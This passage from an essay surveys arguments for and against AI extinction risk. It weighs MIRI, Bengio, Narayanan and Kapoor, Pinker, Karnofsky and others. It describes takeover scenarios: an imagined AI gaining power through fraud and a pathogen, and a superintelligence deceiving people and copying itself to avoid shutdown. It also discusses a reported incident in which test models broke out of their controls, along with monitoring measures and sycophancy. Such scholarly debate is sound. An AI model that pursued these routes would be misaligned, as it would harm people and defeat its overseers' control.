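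Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, compares AI to children whose parents genetically engineered them to be smarter than everyone else. He would expect such children, once grown, mostly to work within existing institutions, not to overthrow the government. But they would presumably have human feelings, and one thing the two sides dispute is whether AI will have anything that plays the same role. Bengio answers that bargains last only while neither party can be confident of defeating the other. A system that could not win would have reason to trade for resources instead of seizing them, so the third premise depends on the fourth.

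To argue that AI could win, Russell asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines make better moves than humans do. MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people, and so get through about two hundred years of thought every week. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, argues that this possibility should worry people even before anyone explains an AI's motive, because people seldom keep around things that could end civilization if those things "tried".

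The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh thinks the chess comparison is the central mistake. In chess, you can be sure that a much stronger player will beat you even if you can't say how. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that in the physical world somebody has to haul the materials, and that preparations for a worldwide attack would be very hard to hide. MIRI concedes part of this, noting that a car a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, but replies that fast thinkers would cut down on slow tests by planning and simulating, as the designers of space probes do.

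The strength of that reply depends on how well people can defend themselves. Lawfare's review lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. If progress is gradual, people will have somewhat weaker AI to help defend them, along with experience of its failures. Bengio is not very reassured by this, because some weapons favor whoever strikes first. An attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret, while defenders can start on a cure only after it has begun to spread.

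A conclusion that needs all four premises is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 percent. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Reaching that figure through these premises would require giving each about 97 percent on average, even if AI control always led to extinction. MIRI would say that many separate paths lead to the same outcome, so blocking one changes little. This is a fair point about the ways a system might gain power, but it is less convincing about training, where one working method could block most of the paths at once.

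### The step from control to extinction

The four premises end with AI in control but don't show that anyone would die. Marcus thinks the case fails at this point. He expects superintelligence eventually, but argues that even if machines had it and were trying to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to everyone's death. He has "never, ever" seen the people who warn of extinction do this with any sophistication. He calls the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt so far, but its account of extinction weak and unconvincing.

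Kaveh also complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and then only "two or three vague paragraphs" to the killing. His main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND Corporation scientist similarly argues that wiping out the species "wouldn't be that easy."

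Yudkowsky and Soares describe the step in the second part of their book, which follows an imaginary AI called Sable. According to a reader's review, *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*, Sable raises money by fraud and theft, builds laboratories and releases a slow pathogen that only it can partly cure. Desperate institutions give it more and more computing power in the hope of treatments, and it uses that power to build robots that replace human workers. Critics can examine this sequence of events, even if they find it far-fetched, as Marcus does.

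They also give reasons why a system in control would not leave people alone. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and doesn't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect." MIRI suggests that waste heat from vast engineering projects could make the Earth uninhabitable. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could rival it, so the first would have reason to remove those people.

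The best reply to Kaveh comes from Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that killing a population is easy once you control it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control would have no need to hurry. The difficulty of moving materials then matters much less. But if the killing can wait for centuries, the argument no longer supports Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030, although it may support a claim that people could lose control by then. Marcus and Kaveh therefore seriously weaken forecasts of extinction within a few years, but do less to weaken the fear of losing control.

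### El Louadi's challenge from the record

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis disputes an earlier link in the chain, Good's idea of self-improving machines. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which he finished in November 2025, says that every experiment designed to produce self-improvement gave modest gains that leveled off after a cycle or two. People, not models, thought of all the important new designs of 2023 to 2025. Progress also became more expensive. He estimates that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. He argues that if AI were improving itself, each step should take less human effort and computing power.

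The exam is a poor measure of this because nobody can score above 100 percent. By 2025 the best models were already answering about nine questions in ten correctly, so the gains had to shrink. His graph of smooth progress shows how far the models' errors should have fallen, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a known formula. A line calculated this way would look smooth whether or not AI had begun to speed up research.

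His point about who invented the new designs is stronger, at least for the years he covers. The natural reply is that Good's feedback loop begins only when machines can do the designers' work, so both sides would predict its absence before then. El Louadi accepts that data through 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration. The four premises also do not depend on the feedback loop. If human researchers brought AI past the human level by ordinary means, the problem of its aims would remain, though people would have more time to work on it.

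El Louadi also discusses sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. He interprets it as excessive deference to people, the opposite of a cold pursuit of power. MIRI cites it as a predictable result of training on human ratings. MIRI's interpretation seems better, because developers wanted helpful answers and partly got pleasing ones. That is a small example of the second premise, though El Louadi is right that flattery is far from a bid for control. He adds that standard techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year. This would be important evidence against the premise, but he gives no figures.

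### Bengio's replies to those who would set the danger aside

Some critics do not dispute the premises but deny that the danger deserves much attention. One objection compares the case for concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite loss outweighs everything else. Bengio replies that the chance is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He adds that many of the harms he fears, such as the loss of democratic government, are finite.

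He also answers the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He says that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of the campaign against child labor, and that people worried about either kind of AI harm want public oversight of the same companies. The comparison shows that two causes can coexist, but it doesn't establish that concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms do.

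Bengio cites fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, in reply to people who expect companies to build only safe AI because unsafe products are bad for business. Companies can profit from a product while other people bear the harm. He accepts that slowing down AI development might delay a cure for cancer, but thinks the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it, and Bengio doesn't estimate the reduction.

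### What remains if a premise fails

If training works and AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the danger of misalignment would be gone, but some company or government would have an obedient system better than anyone else at science and strategy. Bengio treats this as a separate catastrophic risk, because an autocrat could use such a system to stay in power, and one state could use it to dominate others. Smaller groups could also still misuse AI, and alignment could even make some misuse easier, since an obedient system might obey a terrorist.

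AI systems with the wrong aims could harm people who rely on them, even if the systems have no tendency to gather power. A failed attempt to gain power might also kill many people before anyone stopped it. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), Marcus described a more ordinary scenario, in which somebody uses AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates to nuclear war. He called such scenarios "pretty serious", and said of extinction, "I don't know."

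All four premises could also hold without anyone being killed. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems with even a slight regard for human welfare might leave people a comfortable life, because this would take so few of their resources, while keeping nearly everything else for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, they argue that a slight regard could take many forms, very few of which people would welcome. An AI might preserve humans but alter them to suit its other preferences, as people might rid nature of parasites if they could. But even the comfortable version would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and it does not depend on the step that Marcus finds missing.

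## The view that AI is an ordinary technology and catastrophe remains unproven

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think that the people who warn of catastrophe have not made their case, and that they must make it before a government restricts what others may build. They do not accuse those people of bad faith. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue instead that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

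The view that AI is an ordinary technology is partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction and partly advice, and a reader can accept some of it without the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor present the prediction only as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A homeowner's median forecast is that his house will not burn down next year, but he still buys insurance. Similarly, they could be right about the median outcome and AI could still carry a chance of catastrophe worth worrying about. Whether it does depends heavily on their separate arguments about control and resilience.

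### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as language models, from the innovation that turns those methods into products and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Suppose researchers train a model that reads chest scans better than radiologists do. Someone still has to build a product that works with a hospital's software, and the hospital then has to buy it, retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a better model removes few of the limits on the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

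Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduced the thesis to the claim that a long chain of events lies between a gain in AI's capabilities and an effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. On this view, society has many chances to intervene, and the speed of development matters less than it seems to. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power, such as medical licensing, lie outside it.

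Economic data so far fit this view. Derek Thompson, a journalist who rejects its conclusions about safety, grants that economic growth is about average, that US unemployment is below 5 percent, and that employment and wages are rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but considers this the wrong question to ask about a technology that may change what it means to be human.

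Slow adoption is much less reassuring about catastrophe, mainly because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Thompson. The July break-in at Hugging Face raises a second difficulty, because it happened during a test, before any customer had adopted anything. If running such a test counts as a kind of deployment because OpenAI chose to give the models tools and computing power, then deployment can begin inside the company, and regulators who watch only products on the market will miss it.

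The guide also gives evidence that the social effects of AI are hard to predict. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he got the social effects mostly wrong, and he has agreed. They add that AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots feed a user's delusions, surprised nearly everyone, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not happen. They conclude that institutions should prepare to adapt instead of trying to foresee every harm. That seems sensible, but if social effects are so hard to predict, their own forecast of gradual change over decades is also shaky, which makes their thesis less reassuring.

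### Why they expect people to stay in control

People who fear misalignment usually argue that a system much smarter than humans would get its way. Narayanan and Kapoor think this confuses intelligence with power. According to Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they hold that humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense once you separate a system's abilities from the means it has to act. On this view, people decide how much power AI has when they decide what to connect it to.

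Narayanan and Kapoor also think people in the debate define control too narrowly, often considering only two options, which are to give the system the right aims or to have a person approve every action. Engineers already have many others. They can audit a system, monitor it while it runs, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, they give a program only the access its task requires, so that a bookkeeping agent can read invoices but cannot send payments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

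The argument would be more reassuring if people gave AI little access to tools. Cal Newport, a critic of the AI companies, points out that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems. That supports the claim that ordinary engineering can manage them, but it also means that companies have already given them considerable access because it was useful. In the July test, the controls themselves failed. A central question in the dispute is whether OpenAI had built a bad barrier or barriers will stop working as models improve, and one incident can't settle it.

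### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think governments should ignore catastrophic risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the thesis, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for it, "We have work to do but we're on track." He mostly means building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the four kinds of measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose: those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the technical and legal capacity later defenses will need, those that would help whatever AI turns out to be, and those that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

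They contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was enforceable up to a point because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to license model releases, then restrict open models, then perhaps control where researchers may travel. Instead, they favor measures that act closer to the point of harm. A would-be bioterrorist still has to buy materials, find equipment and acquire skills that no manual teaches, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, whether or not the buyer used AI.

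Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of computer security. Automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. But defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers knocked major websites offline in the early years of the internet, and that AI could again give attackers an advantage for a time, especially against hospitals, schools and power grids.

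They derive a standard of proof from this. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They do not rule out precaution. They consider export controls on chips modest, and they think voluntary testing before release could be useful. A mandatory halt to training larger models would have at least the first two features.

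The history they cite consists of harms that societies survived and learned from. Engineers can patch their systems after a computer worm, but if a misaligned AI took permanent control, nobody would be left to fix the problem, so resilience helps only against failures short of that. They also concede that the US government has so far done little to build resilience, because it would take many agencies and legislators working together. This weakens the practical case for preferring resilience, because if Congress will not fund the defenses, the choice may be between clumsy restrictions and doing very little.

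### Whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis doesn't depend on AI being weak. Other skeptics rely more on what AI cannot do. One is Newport (2026), who published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* the day after Hubinger and Coxon spoke out. He says nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine or knows whether one is possible. If one is possible, he thinks building it will take several more major inventions, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without going into technical details.

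Nobody has a blueprint for superintelligence, but developers had none for a program that could write sonnets and find security flaws either. They chose a training procedure, scaled it up and then found out what the result could do. Newport may still be right that this method will stop producing progress, though his essay gives no evidence for the number of missing inventions. He also stresses that language models are only one branch of AI, and that the systems that predict protein structures or drive cars have little to do with them. That weakens his case a little, because superintelligence could come from another branch.

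Unusually for a skeptic, he wants the authorities to intervene. He blames the July break-in on OpenAI's eagerness to pass a milestone on the way to superintelligence, and compares the company's conduct to releasing a fleet of experimental cars onto a highway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. After talking with people close to the companies, he believes that faith in superintelligence drives much of their recklessness, more than money does. He expects "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction, and thinks that is reason enough to act.

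Steven Pinker objects to how arguments for AI catastrophe are constructed. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. In autumn 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward one-liners. He called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paper clips, but insisted that he was attacking ideas, not people.

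Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November, with the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write. In that ending, the superintelligence releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) says Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

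A very detailed story is almost certain to get details wrong, and Pinker can reasonably find this one absurd. But Alexander's probability covers every way AI might kill everyone, and this story describes only one. The objection about chains of assumptions is stronger, and it applies to the four premises that MIRI and Bengio rely on as well as to vivid stories.

Pinker has predicted AI's abilities poorly. Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome mistakes such as failing to count two trophies plus one more. GPT-4, released the next year, could do it. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not infer that somebody alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Newport dismissed self-improvement as a trope, which also looks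 dated now that developers report AI doing part of their research, though this leaves open how much it speeds them up.

These results contradict the claim that language models are stuck at simple reasoning. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about adoption, which predicts slow economic change even with excellent models, or Pinker's point that knowledge of the physical world requires experiment. They also don't show that a superintelligence is possible. But anyone who now dismisses the danger because AI can't do some particular task should consider how quickly earlier examples went out of date.

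### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google, published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in the magazine Noema. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and they think most people who raise the alarm are sincere. But they argue that any path to extinction leads through several checkpoints where people would see the danger growing and could stop it, so extinction does not need to be a global priority now.

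They start from biology, with three ways one species can wipe out another: competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They then ask whether AI could do any of these. A species does not need greater intelligence to wipe out another. Plants helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by altering the atmosphere, and many of the species that died were surely smarter than plants.

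They say AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. A superintelligence would understand this and want to keep people alive, at least until machines could run everything from mining to chip factories by themselves. That is a long way off because robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and every big step toward it would be a chance to reassess the risk. AI also can't hunt people unless somebody gives it weapons of mass destruction, and a government that began to do so should cause alarm whatever one thinks of superintelligence. AI's effect on the climate depends on how many data centers people build.

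Swoboda and colleagues quote two shorter versions of this view. Pinker's advice on a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, wouldn't people notice and turn the computers off? Schmidt has since said that AI could be an existential threat, though mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a list of premises and argue that the later checkpoints would protect no one once a superintelligence exists. It could make money by trading, persuade or deceive people into building what it needs, break into weapons facilities instead of waiting for access, and keep copies of itself in many places so that nobody could switch it off. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate in not building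 it. Such a system may be hard to recognize because new abilities have appeared in models unexpectedly and researchers still struggle to interpret what happens inside them. Cooperation is also uncertain, since no leading laboratory joined the pause that the March 2023 letter asked for.

They treat the later checkpoints a bit quickly. A superintelligence would outmaneuver people almost by definition, but that doesn't show how it would get a chip factory built without anyone noticing. The checkpoints would also help against dangerous AI that is well short of superhuman, which is the kind people will encounter first.

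A more damaging problem is that people may pass the checkpoints on purpose. To the people deciding, each step would look like progress rather than the red flag Richards and colleagues imagine, because a more automated factory cuts costs, a new data center brings revenue and an autonomous weapon may win a war. The argument works only if someone says beforehand which developments would count as a warning and what would follow. In a small test of the argument in the summer of 2026, both Amodei and Altman came out in favor of a slower pace after the Hugging Face break-in. People noticed, as the argument predicts, but it also depends on them stopping, which is harder.

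Richards and colleagues add that society can't prioritize every terrible but unlikely event. They point out that a large asteroid could end civilization, yet governments spend little on deflecting one. But that is a considered choice, because astronomers have good reason to believe that the chance of a large impact in any given century is tiny. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, so the asteroid example is of limited help.

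### Extraordinary claims

Skeptics often justify their starting point with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Andreessen applies it to AI in his 2023 essay, where he calls the fear of AI unscientific and asks what testable hypothesis its proponents offer, what would refute it, and how anyone would know that the danger was close. He rejects the reply that nobody can prove catastrophe won't happen. On this view, the burden of proof lies entirely with those who warn of catastrophe, and the standard is high.

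Probability theory gives the maxim a definite meaning. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 starts at odds of 1 to 999. Raising it to 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, requires evidence that is 111 times more probable if the claim is true. A claim that starts at 8 percent needs evidence only 1.3 times more probable to reach 10 percent.

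So the maxim is sound, but people can't use it to decide how much proof to demand until they say how improbable the claim was before the evidence came in. How strange a claim sounds is a poor guide to its probability. Andreessen regards AI as software that people write and run, so for him the extraordinary claim is that it could turn on them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, so for him the extraordinary claim is that people could do it.

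Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) suggest in *Why They Disagree* that such differences are typical. They used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts or what is valuable. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the models had to infer many unstated premises. Still, if the result holds, much of the disagreement over which claim is extraordinary is about forecasts, and evidence can at least narrow it.

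### Karnofsky's hidden priors

In 2021, two years before Andreessen made his demand, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* addressed the intuition behind it, that expecting AI to transform the world this century is too wild. Karnofsky had felt this himself. He thinks people who react this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim improbable. When a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, for example, people think of the thousands of start-ups that didn't become Google. Each such comparison implies a prior probability, and once someone states it, others can check whether it is as low as it feels.

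The forecasts he wanted to defend concerned AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave such AI a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. If it arrived, he saw at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could found a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying these by the 2100 estimate gives about a 33 percent chance that humanity loses its leading role and 17 percent for the galactic outcome. He summed this up as a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history.

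The lowest prior that this century is the most important comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so the prior for ours is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

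Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead, everyone alive now is among the earliest people, who are better placed than most to influence what follows. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. If there is a 10 percent chance that it will spread through the galaxy in the next 10,000 years, each of those 100 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when the expansion begins.

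He admits that this is still about a hundred times too low for his claim. To close the gap, he adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, that growth can't continue at the present rate for more than about 80 more centuries, and that less than a century separates the first programmable computers from AI that rivals people at recognizing speech. These facts do make the present look unusual, but he never says how much each should raise the prior, so a skeptic who thinks they raise it tenfold rather than a hundredfold has made no obvious mistake. The prior also applies to a claim about the galaxy, which someone can fear a pandemic designed with AI's help without believing.

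A second prior is based on how long people have been trying to build human-level AI, rather than on cosmic history. Karnofsky takes it from a report by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped to run, which also produced the studies behind his remaining two priors. The report's method extends an old puzzle about how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it rose on each of the past N days. Laplace put the chance of a first failure tomorrow at 1 in N + 2, which shrinks as the record lengthens but never reaches zero. The report treats each year without human-level AI like a day on which the sun rose, and the arrival of such AI like the first day on which it doesn't.

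The report estimates what chance of human-level AI someone should assign if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI each year since the field began in 1956, and whether it had succeeded. Its best guess is that by 2021 this person should have given human-level AI an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. The plausible range for 2036 was 1 to 18 percent. Sixty-five years of failure is a short record, so it is only weak evidence against success soon. Counting from the dawn of civilization changes the estimates less than one might expect if one measures research effort or computing power instead of years, because so much of the total falls in the coming decades.

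This is Karnofsky's most effective reply. Starting from 8 percent, he needs only slightly favorable evidence to reach his 10 percent for 2036. To get from 13 percent to 50 percent for 2060, he needs evidence that is nearly seven times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. That is a real burden, but far smaller than the one Andreessen has in mind. The reply is weakest in assuming that building human-level AI resembles a series of similar attempts, any of which might succeed. If it requires a discovery that nobody is close to, as Newport believes, we can learn little from counting attempts.

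The third prior is economic. World output has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might raise that to 100 percent. Nothing like it has happened before, and growth in rich countries was slowing when he wrote. He finds this objection reasonable, and it makes him skeptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over a longer span, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that history reaches explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year, between 2043 and 2065. Its author warns against reading it closely, because the model can't properly account for even the Industrial Revolution. Still, it shows that the claim "the world doesn't change that fast" depends on the period one considers.

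One period of overconfidence about human-level AI is a reason for caution about the latest forecast, but a much weaker one than repeated overconfidence would be. Karnofsky relies on a review which found that excessive optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts exaggerate even that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

Karnofsky also objects more broadly that these rules of thumb are too general. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and a rule of always assuming otherwise would mislead the people who most needed to know. One can reply that a rule that is right 999 times in 1,000 is a good rule, unless the remaining error is very harmful.

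He meets only part of Andreessen's demand. His priors concern the arrival of transformative AI, which might go well. The claim that it would lead to catastrophe still needs its own evidence, and Andreessen's questions about what would refute the fear are fair. But Andreessen also needs to say how improbable he thinks catastrophe is and where that figure comes from. Until he does, nobody can tell whether the proof on offer is extraordinary enough.

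### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that any estimated probability of extinction by AI lacks a sound basis, whichever side supplies it. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter they later renamed AI as Normal Technology. The essay considers the ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic to accept a probability, and finds that each fails in this case.

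An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Without past cases, a forecaster could still rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are future inventions and the behavior of governments, which no physical theory covers.

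Estimates of the risk rest on judgment, and they differ widely. In one forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates from skilled general forecasters. Before the present dispute, Pinker argued in an essay on apocalyptic fears that estimates become unreliable for very improbable events in complex systems, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes.

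Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't decide whom to trust on rare events by comparing forecasters' track records. Two forecasters each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. An observer would want the scores to reflect that error.

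Track records hardly distinguish the two forecasters. If her floor is ε, here 0.01, they differ only on the fraction ε of events below it, and only slightly there. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, her average disadvantage is on the order of ε², while luck makes individual scores vary far more. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. No forecaster will ever have such a record, so a good record on elections is no evidence that a forecaster isn't wildly overestimating the risk of extinction.

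Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. The scoring argument applies poorly to extinction, since nobody would be left to impose the penalty. For the same reason, scoring could never show that a forecaster had put the risk too low.

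They also argue from political principle that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people who want restrictions justify them by citing high probabilities and so must defend those numbers, while opponents need not defend low ones. They still recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

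They find some forecasts useful, such as predictions about how AI will perform on a test or affect employment. Predictions about milestones like these can build up a track record. When a forecasting site gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, they agreed with the number. But the site had defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought made the forecast nearly useless to policymakers.

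Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risk of AI catastrophe can't be estimated, but also that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The second claim requires some idea of how large the risk is with and without restrictions, which they say nobody has. One reader of their essay asked whether uncertainty weakens both sides of the argument. The reader accepted that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. Funding better vaccines would help in both cases, while leaving the training of ever larger models unrestricted would help only if the risk is small or restrictions wouldn't work.

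"AI as Normal Technology" has a similar problem with reference classes. It groups AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that AI will behave like them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they use this class only to forecast adoption, for which history offers many examples, and not to forecast extinction. That reply is consistent, but it means the history of electricity gives no more reason to think extinction unlikely than the history of animal extinctions gives to think it likely.

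Another reader noted that any such number is unclear unless it comes with a stated level of precaution. The risk from an asteroid can be estimated on the assumption that people do nothing, because the asteroid is coming anyway. AI has no such baseline. If people did nothing there would be no AI, and companies already work on making their systems controllable, since customers want products that obey them. A figure of 10 percent might mean the risk with today's precautions, with the precautions people will adopt once they are frightened, or with none. A legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, and a single probability of doom does not show that.

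A government that refuses to use a number must still judge the danger, because it has to either restrict AI or leave it alone. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, called the habit of hiding that judgment in a default "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, the other assumes AI is dangerous until somebody proves it safe, and each asks the other to prove its case first. Narayanan and Kapoor do better because they give a reason for their default, which is that coercion needs justifying. But that reason is about liberty and is not evidence that the danger is small.

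## Whether the people who warn believe what they say

Whether Dario Amodei believes his own warnings is a question of fact, even though nobody can read his mind. A good way to weigh the evidence is to ask how hard it would be to fake. In July 2025 Amodei angrily denied on a podcast that he wanted to control the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). He would have said this whether or not it was true, so the interview is useless as evidence. It is harder to fake a belief by giving up money for it, or by stating it years before there was anything to sell. Private messages and documents that can get a company sued may also be better evidence than an interview.

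Someone can sincerely fear that AI will kill everyone and still deceive himself about why his own company should be building it, so we should ask about the two beliefs separately.

### Coxon's resignation

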